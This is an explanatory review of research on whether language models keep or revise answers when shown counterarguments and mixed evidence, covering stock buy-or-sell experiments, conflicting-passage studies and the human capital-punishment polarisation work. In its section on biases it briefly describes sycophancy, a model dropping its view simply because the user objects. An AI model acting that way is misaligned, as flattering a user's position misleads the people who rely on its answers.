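# How language models revise or keep their positions when shown counterarguments and mixed evidence

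## What it means for a language model to hold or change a position

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use it by typing a request, called the prompt, and reading the continuation. When asked for its view, the model usually gives one, such as that a stock is worth buying, a statement is true, or a policy is a bad idea. Research since about 2023 has examined whether and how such answers change when the prompt also contains arguments for or against them.

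A language model's initial preference is the answer it leans towards at the outset, such as buying a certain company's shares. Material in the prompt that agrees with this preference is supporting evidence, material that opposes it is counter-evidence, and the two together are mixed evidence. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the model abandons its initial preference. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that in six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the flip rate was close to 100% when the prompt contained only counter-evidence. The rate fell sharply when the prompt also contained any supporting evidence, even though counter-evidence was always in the majority. For example, a model that initially preferred to buy the shares often still recommended buying them when the prompt gave more reasons to sell than to buy.

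Lee and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Whether that term is accurate depends on how strong the initial preference was and what a sensible reasoner with the same starting view would have done.

### Where a position comes from

Some positions come from parametric memory, meaning what a model learned in training and can state without being given it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues used 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 index for five years, because the models were likely to know them. They gave each model equal numbers of buy and sell arguments and took its choice as a sign of its position from memory. That inference is reasonable but not certain, since a model that tends to answer "buy" for any company would look the same as one with an opinion about each company.

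A position can also come from the prompt. A model has learned nothing about a newly invented company, so its recommendation depends on the description it is given and its general habits. The model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed during an ordinary conversation, so a change of position means that the model gave a different answer because it received different text. In a new conversation without the arguments, the model leans the way it did originally.

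The third source is the model's own earlier answer. Chat programs normally give the model the conversation so far at every turn, so its first reply becomes part of the input for its second. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025), a perspective article without experiments, describes how this could create a feedback loop in which an early assumption stays in the text and later replies build on it to stay consistent. A model that sticks to its answer in the tenth turn may be drawing on memory or just continuing a transcript that already contains that answer.

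### How researchers measure it

The simplest method is forced choice, in which the experimenter allows only two answers, such as "buy" and "sell". Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a single answer is weak evidence of a leaning, and experimenters repeat the question. Lee and colleagues asked ten times per stock. They shuffled the order of the arguments each time because a model may favour whatever it reads first or last.

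Forced choice can miss large changes in a model's position. A model that goes from 95% to 55% in favour of buying still answers "buy" on most trials. Token probabilities are a finer measure. Before a model produces a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to each candidate, and if the developer exposes these probabilities, an experimenter can compare those for "buy" and "sell". Experimenters can also use rating scales, either by asking the model to state its confidence as a number or by having a second model read and score the answer.

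Different measures of a model's position need not agree. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) point out in *Martingale Score* that neither token probabilities nor self-reported scores reliably track how sure a model is. They had a separate judge model, such as GPT-4o, read each stage of another model's reasoning and score the belief expressed there from 0 to 1. They say they use "belief" loosely, for what a model's output expresses, and leave aside whether a model believes things as a person does. In this report, "belief" likewise means the answers a model gives and the confidence it expresses in them.

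### Bayes' rule and the strength of a starting view

To call a model stubborn one needs some idea of how far it ought to have moved. The usual standard is Bayesian updating, which is easiest to follow in terms of odds. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

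Suppose an analyst thinks a share price has an 80% chance of rising over the next year, or odds of 4 to 1. Then the company loses a large customer, and such news precedes 30% of rises and 60% of falls. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the odds drop to 2 to 1. The analyst now puts the chance of a rise at about 67% and still recommends buying. A colleague who began at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, applies the same ratio, ends at 3 to 4, or about 43%, and switches to selling. Both gave the news the same weight, but only the colleague changed their answer on a forced-choice test.

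So a low flip rate is not by itself a sign of bias, since it may only reflect a strong prior. Lee and colleagues found that the models with the strongest initial preferences were the hardest to move. When several pieces of evidence point in different directions, the calculation is more complicated, but it still counts the prior only once.

### Biases that look like a strong prior

Confirmation bias means seeking out evidence, or giving it more weight, because it agrees with a view one already holds. In the formula, this bias counts the starting view twice, once as the prior odds and again when it inflates or shrinks the likelihood ratio. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, contrasts weighing evidence impartially to reach a conclusion with building a case for a conclusion already drawn.

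Reasonable skepticism is hard to distinguish from bias. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) concede that someone who has thought hard about a question may reasonably trust that earlier thinking over a new claim, especially one from a political opponent, and that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their paper. They think a person goes too far by distorting new information so that it always favours the old view, because no evidence could then correct an error.

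Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to become more confident in an answer merely because one has already given it. Researchers can test for it by showing a model its earlier answer in one condition, hiding it in another, and keeping everything else the same.

Sycophancy is agreeing with a view because the user holds it, not because of the reasons given. It often works against confirmation bias, since a sycophantic model drops its own position as soon as the user objects. The two are easily confused. Du applies the term "confirmation bias" to chatbots that go along with a loaded question, such as one asking why a theory is definitely true. But these chatbots are confirming the user's view, and may have had no leaning of their own or the opposite one.

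### The capital punishment experiment

The worry that mixed evidence hardens opinions predates language models and comes largely from an experiment on people by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They expected people with strong views to accept findings that supported those views at face value and criticize the rest, so that people on opposite sides would move further apart after reading the same inconclusive research.

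*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the original procedure and figures. From 151 Stanford undergraduates who had answered a class survey, the experimenters chose 48 with strong and consistent opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half opposed. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and rated how far it had shifted their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read the study's methods and criticisms of them, judged how well the research had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short explanation, and rated the shift in their views again.

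Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the other study by 3.1 points, while opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8 points. After reading everything, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

In the ratings taken halfway through, both groups reported moving toward a study's result when they had seen only its result card. Supporters became less favourable after reading that the penalty does not deter, and opponents became a little more favourable after reading that it does. After they had also read the methods and criticisms, however, each group reported moving further toward its original position, whichever study it had just read. If these ratings are accurate, the groups moved apart less because the findings conflicted than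 because participants had a chance to dispute the findings.

But the ratings are a weakness of the study, because they recorded only how much the students thought they had changed. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a later paper on disputes over violent video games, points out that nobody asked the students for their attitude after the reading, so it couldn't be compared with their starting attitude. A person who has just spent half an hour defending a view may well feel surer of it without having changed their attitude. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found polarisation in reported change on capital punishment. Among replications that instead measured attitudes before and after and took the difference, Guess and Coppock found none that showed polarisation.

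An average can hide differences between individuals. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that a real shift from a moderate view to a more extreme one does happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguished this from a shift from a neutral view to a moderate one, which they thought was better described as articulating a position. They also offered data suggesting that people change their views simply by thinking about the issue, with or without new evidence.

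Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same pattern, with larger reported shifts than among the original students. They object to the 1979 design because every participant read mixed evidence, so there was no group that read something else to compare them with and isolate the effect of the mixture.

In their own experiment, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read one of five pairs of reports: two for deterrence, two against, one of each, two inconclusive, or one inconclusive and one that took a side. The main survey had 686 participants, according to the corrected count in the *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Among both supporters and opponents, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale for people shown two reports in favour than for those shown two against. The comparison between the mixed pair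 and the inconclusive pair is more telling. If mixed evidence polarises people, it should raise supporters' belief in deterrence and lower opponents' belief. Guess and Coppock estimated that belief was about 0.3 points higher with the mixed pair in both groups. The difference was not statistically significant among supporters, but among opponents it was significant at the 5% level after adjusting for people's earlier views and background. Guess and Coppock add that averages cannot rule out a backlash in particular individuals.

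One substantial result points the other way. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes directly, before and after people rated a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action or gun control. They found polarisation among participants who knew a lot about politics and among those with strong prior attitudes. On affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third ended up on average 27% more extreme than they started. People with strong views or more knowledge also spent 25 to 50% longer reading arguments they disagreed with, and when participants listed their thoughts, nearly all those about such arguments were attempts to refute them. The subgroups were small, around 40 people each, and the analysis compares people with their earlier selves, not with others randomly given different material. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, and it fits the hint in the 1979 ratings that arguing back causes the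 polarisation.

### Two meanings of "entrench"

Writers on both people and models say that mixed evidence "entrenches" a view, which can mean either that the view survives the evidence (the weak sense) or that the evidence makes it stronger (the strong sense). The analyst who went from 80% to 67% and kept recommending the stock is entrenched only in the weak sense, because the figure fell rather than rose.

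The stock experiment provides evidence about the weak sense. Lee and colleagues write of preferences that harden into entrenched biases, but a flip rate only measures whether a model changed its answer, and a model can keep its answer while becoming less confident in it. Lord and colleagues made the strong claim, which later work on people has mostly failed to support.

He and colleagues also use the strong sense when they define belief entrenchment in models as a systematic drift of beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, whatever the evidence. To count as systematic, the drift has to show up across many questions, because when a model grows more confident in a single answer, the evidence may have justified it.

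Testing the strong claim on a model requires a graded measure of confidence and a comparison with the same model's answers when the prompt contains no evidence, or only neutral text. That comparison is difficult with people, because they can't unread an argument and the control group has to consist of other people. An experimenter can ask the same model the same question in a new conversation as often as the budget allows.

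## Factual questions with passages for and against the model's answer

Two years before the stock experiment, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found much the same pattern with factual questions. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, they tested eight models, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, on questions such as who produced a certain film. The models nearly always gave up an answer when the prompt contained only passages that contradicted it, but kept it far more often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting it. Xie and colleagues called this a strong confirmation bias.

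Many chatbots run a web search and add the results to the prompt before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The results can contradict each other or what the model learned in training.

### Building a conflict for each model

Xie and colleagues first asked each model questions without any passages, to find out which answers they would need to contradict. They took the questions from two existing collections. PopQA has about 14,000 questions on named people, places and works, and StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. Each model also wrote a paragraph of background to go with its answer. The researchers dropped questions the model declined to answer but kept those it got wrong, since a model learns its errors in training too.

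Next they chose a rival answer. On PopQA this was another name of the same type, or the true answer if the model had been wrong. On StrategyQA it was the opposite answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage presenting the rival answer as fact. One passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website and a royal palace there.

The researchers then used a separate program, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to confirm that each passage supported its answer. On 200 examples that they reviewed by hand, the program was right 99% of the time. Next, each model read its own background paragraph and answered again, and the researchers discarded the question if the answer changed. This removed 4.7% of ChatGPT's PopQA questions and 16.6% of those for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. Of 14,267 PopQA questions, about 7,900 remained after all the steps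 for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4. The results therefore describe answers a model gives firmly, and may not hold for answers it gives less firmly.

In the experiment itself, the model chose between its original answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The memorization ratio is

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

where f_m is the number of times the model chose its original answer and f_c the number of times it chose the rival. A ratio of 100% means that it never switched. The formula ignores "uncertain", which makes little difference on PopQA, where models rarely chose it. On StrategyQA, however, ChatGPT chose it in about a third of trials when the passages were evenly split, so its ratio there describes only the other two thirds.

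### When every passage disagrees with the model

Earlier researchers had mostly made contrary passages by swapping one name for another. Xie and colleagues also tried this, producing sentences such as one that makes London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. The models tended to keep their original answers, and larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than smaller ones. This seems to reflect sensitivity to context more than resistance to counterevidence, because the rest of the sentence shows that the name is wrong.

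Coherent passages had the opposite effect. When shown two of them against its answer and none for it, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, and GPT-4 had a ratio of 8.9%. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer and attributed 34 of them to ambiguous passages, leading questions or common knowledge that no passage could plausibly overturn.

Coherent text is still more persuasive to newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements about matters such as national capitals, either alone or elaborated in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. Every model was more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the bare statement, by a median of 19 percentage points.

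A single contrary sentence is usually enough to change some commercial models' answers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one before each of 450 PopQA questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the sentence at least 97% of the time, even on the most popular subjects. Llama 4 Maverick did so least often, but still 72% of the time on popular subjects.

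GPT-5.5 more likely named a different director for a famous film because it took the text as something the user wanted it to answer from than because one unsupported sentence convinced it. Jeripity Venkata tested this explanation on 100 of the questions by changing only the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models in the study gave the document's answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer in 6% of cases, Claude in 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%. Llama 4 Maverick still gave it in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%, so the instruction explains less for those two models.

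Telling even a strong model to answer from its own knowledge doesn't always stop a passage from changing its answer. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) identified the answer each of six models favoured on questions with more than one defensible answer, then tested the same contradictions in several kinds of task. Told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. This study used full passages on open questions, whereas Jeripity Venkata used one sentence on a settled fact and warned of errors, which may be why GPT-5.2 kept its original answer so much less often than GPT-5.5.

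The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, did not work perfectly either. In tests by Sun and colleagues, every model did worse when the passage contradicted its own answer. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible and contradicted its answer than when the passage agreed with it. So the instruction strongly affects how much models rely on memory or the passage, but they still use both.

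Instructions may have mattered in the 2023 experiment too. In a side test, Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT one irrelevant passage that neither supported nor contradicted its answer. ChatGPT gave its original answer only 9.8% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, although it had answered the same questions firmly before. It seems to have treated the passage as the only source it was allowed to use, which ruled out any answer the passage didn't mention.

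That changes how to read the 3.7%, because the models switched under one-sided evidence partly because they were following the task. Part of the recovery under mixed evidence may therefore have come from a passage that made the original answer available again. Sun and colleagues cite a related 2024 result by Kortukov and others, in which models were more likely to stick to a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text, even in passing.

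### When the passages disagree with each other

The main results for mixed evidence are the memorization ratios that Xie and colleagues measured with different numbers of passages for and against the model's answer. The columns below give the number of supporting passages first and opposing passages second.

| Model and questions | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
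|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 2.6% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 13.0% | 46.0% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 88.7% |

One supporting passage makes a large difference. With two passages against its answer, GPT-4's ratio on PopQA is 8.9%, and adding one in favour raises it to 50.3%. The number of passages on each side still matters a great deal, and on PopQA most models went with the majority most of the time. With one passage for and two against, GPT-4 was the only one of the eight models to keep its answer more than half the time. On StrategyQA, five of the eight did. Vicuna-7B had the highest ratio there, 86.1%, but it also kept its answer 44.9% of the time with no supporting passages.

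Small differences between these figures mean little. GPT-4's ratio on PopQA with one passage for its answer and one against is 65.4% here but 61.9% in the researchers' separate analysis of passage order.

All of these passages came from a 2023 pipeline, and language models wrote most of them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used real web text and newer models. Its yes-or-no questions covered disputed matters, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question had about nine passages, and the two sides were nearly even overall. When shown all the passages for a question, the four main models changed their answers on 10.4% to 21.5% of questions. On a sample of 200 questions, they changed their answers on 63% to 68% when shown only opposing passages. Qwen3-32B had the widest gap, from 10.4% to 67.3%.

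Naphade also started some trials with one passage on each side and then added more against the model's answer. Models changed their answers less often than when they were given only opposing passages, and it took more opposing passages to change them. This comes closest to repeating the 2023 result on later models, though the questions were more open to argument than a question like who produced a film.

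Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) make a similar comparison in *When Evidence Conflicts*, testing six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 920 health questions. They scored whether each answer was correct, but did not track whether the model had kept its original answer. Average accuracy was 82.4% with no document and 42.5% with only a document arguing for the wrong answer. When the models saw both that document and a correct one, accuracy was 82.5% or 71.4%, depending on which came first. The models were usually right without any document, so the correct document usually agreed with them. Accuracy may have recovered because the models favored text that agreed with them, or because the correct document was better argued.

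Keeping an answer helps only if the answer is right. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) describes conflicts between two passages on PopQA and StrategyQA questions in several languages. Models were most accurate when they already had the right answer in every language tested. A wrong belief brought up by the question's language could lead a model to pass over a correct passage in another language.

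### How well "confirmation bias" fits

ChatGPT showed little confirmation bias. When given one passage supporting its answer and one opposing it, it kept its answer less than half the time on PopQA and exactly half the time on StrategyQA, about as often as one would expect from a reader with no prior view.

The uneven mixes also show whether a model leans towards one side. A model with no leaning would follow a two-to-one majority equally often whichever side it was on, so its ratio with one passage for and two against and its ratio with two for and one against would add up to 100. ChatGPT's ratios add up to 99 on StrategyQA and 116 on PopQA. GPT-4's add up to 135 and 141, a clear lean towards its own answers. PaLM 2, a Google model, leaned towards the rival answer on PopQA, where its ratios add up to only 86. The label could therefore describe GPT-4's lean, although a firm prior would produce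 the same lean.

Xie and colleagues make a better argument for confirmation bias in an appendix, where they cut one of the two passages down to its bare answer. With both passages intact, ChatGPT chose the rival answer on 56.7% of PopQA questions and kept its original answer on 42.7%. Cutting down the rival passage reduced the rival answer's share to 18.8%, but cutting down the supporting passage left the original answer's share almost unchanged, at 43.9%. The researchers take this unequal treatment as a sign that the bias is strong.

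The researchers themselves mention that the model already has the background to its own answer in memory, which offers a more innocent explanation. Someone who knows why Paris was the capital of France gains nothing from a paragraph explaining it, but would want to hear a lot about Néma. The test shows that ChatGPT's knowledge made up for the missing passage, not that ChatGPT undervalued the rival passage when it had one to read. The full supporting passage had no more effect than the bare answer, which if anything suggests that ChatGPT was not counting the same background twice.

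In these data, the models came closest to entrenchment when the researchers gave them two passages on each side instead of one. The balance was the same, but seven of the eight models kept their answers more often on PopQA. ChatGPT's ratio rose by 20 points and Vicuna-33B's by 24. If adding equal evidence on both sides makes a model more likely to keep its answer, that would be hard to justify.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. On StrategyQA, the ratio barely moved for five models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and rose by 10 to 13 points for the other three. Unlike the original passages, some of the added ones were written by humans. They came from Wikipedia for PopQA and from the annotators' notes for StrategyQA, and they always supported the true answer. If the model's answer was true, the extra pair might be a Wikipedia passage supporting it and another invented passage opposing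 it. If the answer was false, any human-written passage opposed it. The published ratios combine both cases, so the rise could come partly from better evidence for correct answers.

Even a clean rise would not show entrenchment in the strong sense, because the filters left only questions that a model answered the same way each time. The ratio therefore starts at about 100%, and any mixture of passages can only lower it. Xie and colleagues measured how often models kept their original answers.

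A graded measure, such as a probability, can show changes in either direction, and recent models seem to change their estimates too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, for the probability of a biological hypothesis as experimental results came in one at a time. On average, the models raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but by more than the results justified. The hypotheses were obscure, for example that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, so the models probably didn't lean strongly toward an answer beforehand.

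### Passages the model wrote itself

Another possible flaw in the design is that each model wrote the background paragraph that later served as its supporting passage, while ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages for all the models. A model that preferred its own writing would therefore appear to prefer its own opinion.

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, give some grounds for this worry. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models a Wikipedia passage beside a passage of matched length written by a language model. Only one of the two led to the right answer. When it was the passage the model itself had written, three of the four models scored above 90%. When it was the Wikipedia passage, none scored above 23%, even though each model had answered correctly from that passage alone. The models also preferred text by other models to the Wikipedia passages, but usually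 preferred their own most strongly.

Tan and colleagues then looked at questions where neither passage matched the model's memory, to rule out agreement with memory as the cause of its preference for model-written text. The preference remained. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 followed the text it had written 68% of the time and the Wikipedia text 13% of the time. This was partly because the model-written passages resembled the question more closely, and partly because the Wikipedia passages often broke off mid-thought. When the researchers cut off the model-written passages in the same way, the preference shrank, by more than half for the larger Llama 2 model on those questions.

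A general preference for model-written text can't explain GPT-4's lean, because when there was one passage on each side, models had written both. If authorship explains the lean, GPT-4 must either prefer its own writing or write more convincingly than ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the only model that wrote both its own passage and the rival one, and it had the lowest ratio of the eight models in that condition on both PopQA and StrategyQA. This fits either explanation, though ChatGPT also differs from the other models in many other ways.

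Later work makes it less likely that models favour their own passages because they prefer their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, points out that in the data from Tan and colleagues, a model's own passage normally restates the answer the model already gives, so a preference for its own writing can't be separated from a preference for its own answer. Żatuchin reanalysed a larger experiment in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Over 21,828 choices, five models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points more than their general preferences would predict, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis could have detected an effect of about 4 points or more. All five models did prefer model-written text in general.

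*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a similar result for documents rewritten by a language model. Models seemed to prefer rewrites from their own family, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the rewrite still contained the answer.

A simple experiment in which one outside writer produced both passages would settle the matter for the 2023 result. Without that experiment, the best evidence is that Naphade found much the same contrast between one-sided and mixed evidence using web pages that none of the tested models had written for the purpose.

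### Popularity, order and size

Xie and colleagues found that models kept their answers more often on popular subjects, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 had a ratio of about 80% on the most popular questions. They describe this as a stronger confirmation bias and suggest that the model had seen those facts more often in training. But a claim that appears often in training is also more likely to be true than one that appears rarely, so greater resistance on popular subjects is easy to defend.

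Some 2026 models still switch answers more often on less popular subjects, while others no longer do. Jeripity Venkata had each model answer a question before it saw the contrary sentence. GPT-5.5 then switched on 95% of the least popular subjects and 71% of the most popular, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed nearly the same gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time on both. The questions had not been filtered to keep only those the models answered firmly, and GPT-5.5 had answered only 62% of them correctly unaided, so its first answers on obscure subjects may often have been little more than guesses. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear popularity effect in 17 of the 31 open models. It was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, perhaps because those models trained on so much text that they know rare facts firmly too.

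How changeable a fact is may predict resistance better than its popularity does, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference talk. Models were harder to persuade on facts that change over time or that people dispute. That is unfortunate, since models most need to accept newer documents on facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect on PopQA when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concern things that never change, such as who directed a film.

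The order of the passages can matter as much as their content. In the 2023 experiment, PaLM 2 kept its PopQA answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came second. For Llama2-7B the figures were 33.3% and 82.8%. Both models favoured the passage they read last, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the one it read first, and order had little effect on GPT-4. If the order had been fixed, Llama2-7B would have appeared to have either a strong confirmation bias or the reverse, depending on which passage came last. Xie and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order in their other tests.

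In the newer studies, the earlier passage has more influence. All six models that Han and colleagues tested on health questions were more accurate when the correct document came first, and reversing the two documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers. Putting the correct document second lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 but only 2 for Qwen3.5-9B. Naphade found a smaller effect in the same direction, with Llama-3.1-70B 3.5% more likely to keep its answer when the supporting passage came first.

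Larger models seem to keep their positions more when shown evidence. Naphade ran ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 100 questions and measured how far the evidence moved the probability each gave to "yes". In the curve that best fits the results, the probability moves about a fifth less for a model ten times larger, but size accounts for less than half of the variation. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models relied more on memory. Part of the reason is that several of the smallest models could not name the author of a single book in the test, so they were not giving up an answer when they repeated a false one.

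Post-training also affects how often a model gives its memorised answer, but the direction differs between model families. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer 13 percentage points less often, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave it 21 points more often.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that the wording of the question had the largest effect. They first stated a false capital for a country, then either asked for the capital outright or had the model complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". That choice alone changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points. A memorization ratio from one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model would respond to another.

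## Stock recommendations with buy and sell arguments

The stock experiment by Lee and colleagues tests a model's leaning rather than its memory of a fact, because whether to buy a company's shares has no settled answer. In the experiments with passages, a model that kept its answer about who directed a film may have been right and the passage wrong. The stock experiment also controls the evidence more tightly, because every argument includes the amount by which it should move the share price.

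### How the experiment worked

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 3,416 invented arguments, four for buying and four for selling the stock of each of the 427 companies. Half were based on events and half on financial figures, and each had to include a predicted price change of exactly 5%. One argument for buying Microsoft cites internal sources about a quantum computing service that is about to launch. One for selling eBay uses slower sales growth abroad to justify a predicted 5% fall.

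Ten trials per company, each with two reasons to buy and two to sell, established a model's initial preference. The prompt ruled out "hold", which many analysts would choose when the reasons are balanced, so the answers show only which option a model recommends when it has to pick between buying and selling. In one published example, about the oil producer Diamondback Energy, the model listed two expected gains of 5% and two expected losses of 5%, called the net effect positive and recommended buying.

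The six models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, all released by mid-2025.

### What the models preferred

The preference score for a stock is

score = |B − S| / N

where B is the number of buy decisions, S the number of sell decisions and N the number of trials. Eight buys and two sells give |8 − 2| / 10 = 0.6. Two buys and eight sells also give 0.6, because the absolute value removes the direction, so the score measures only how lopsided the choices are. Chance alone also pushes it above zero. A model that tossed a fair coin ten times per stock would score about 0.25 on average, so a modest score for a single stock says very little.

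Lee and colleagues reported scores for groups of companies, from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). The table gives the scores for four groups, ordered from highest to lowest market value.

| Model | Largest quarter | Second | Third | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
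| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

In all six models, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarter was significant at the 0.1% level. Choosing the two most extreme quarters after seeing the scores makes this test easier to pass, but the decline with size is fairly steady. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that a separate set of Qwen models was more confident about larger companies.

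Most of the six models also favoured technology companies. Lee and colleagues attribute both preferences to popularity, since large and well-known companies probably appear more often in the training text.

They used a different method to test a third preference, between momentum and contrarian investing. A momentum investor expects a recent trend to continue, and a contrarian expects it to reverse. Each prompt contained one argument of each style, one for buying and one for selling, both with a predicted move of 5%. The buy argument was contrarian in half the prompts and momentum in the other half, so a model that always bought would have sided with each style half the time. All six models chose the contrarian side more often than chance would explain. The preference was strongest in Qwen3-235B and only slight in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though still statistically significant there (p = 0.005).

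The way Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the arguments may partly explain that result. In the published example, the momentum argument is that Apple's shares have dropped below their 50-day average and will drop further. The contrarian argument is that the same decline has gone too far and a rebound is due. Only the contrarian argument includes an answer to the other side, which could make it more convincing even to a reader with no preference.

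### A view of the company or a habit of buying

Adding one to a signed score and halving the result gives the share of buy decisions. Llama 4 Scout therefore chose to buy about 94% of the time for the largest companies and 92% for the smallest. Company size mattered more for DeepSeek-V3, but that model also chose to buy 83% of the time in its least favoured group. Much of the lean towards buying may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "buy" rather than anything the models learned about particular companies.

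Hiding the company's name is one way to check. *Your AI, On a Dial* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, ran the balanced test on five open models with the same 427 companies. It is mainly about a way to adjust a model's leaning from inside, but the team also replaced the company's ticker and name with "redacted".

| Model | Score with the name | Score without the name |
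|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.623 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.026 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0.291 |
| Mistral Small | −0.029 | 0.650 |

Llama 4 Scout's lean disappeared when the company names were removed, which suggests that it depended on the companies. Qwen3-8B kept most of its lean, so a large part of it was probably a habit of favouring one answer regardless of the company. Gemma and Mistral Small had no overall lean with the names present but leaned towards buying without them, which neither explanation predicts.

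The redacted prompt also told the model to rely solely on the financial evidence. Even with the name hidden, arguments that mention Azure or the 737 MAX reveal the company.

Small changes in wording can matter more than the name. When Park and colleagues told Mistral Small that earlier tests had found no strong lean in its decisions and asked it to weigh both sides evenly, its score rose from −0.029 to 1.000, which means it bought every time. The two teams also got different scores from the same models. Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.82 and 0.89 in the 2025 experiment and 0.62 in the follow-up, and Mistral Small went from slightly positive to about zero. "Buy" came before "sell" in the 2025 prompt, whereas the follow-up alternated the order and told models to pick the direction the evidence leaned. Either change could have removed some of the lean.

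Company names also affect recommendations when real figures replace the invented arguments. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) describes a test of whether a model relied only on the supplied data when it picked the 20 best-value shares from about 500 companies, using measures such as price relative to earnings. The ranking also depended on what the model associated with the names, which could override the figures.

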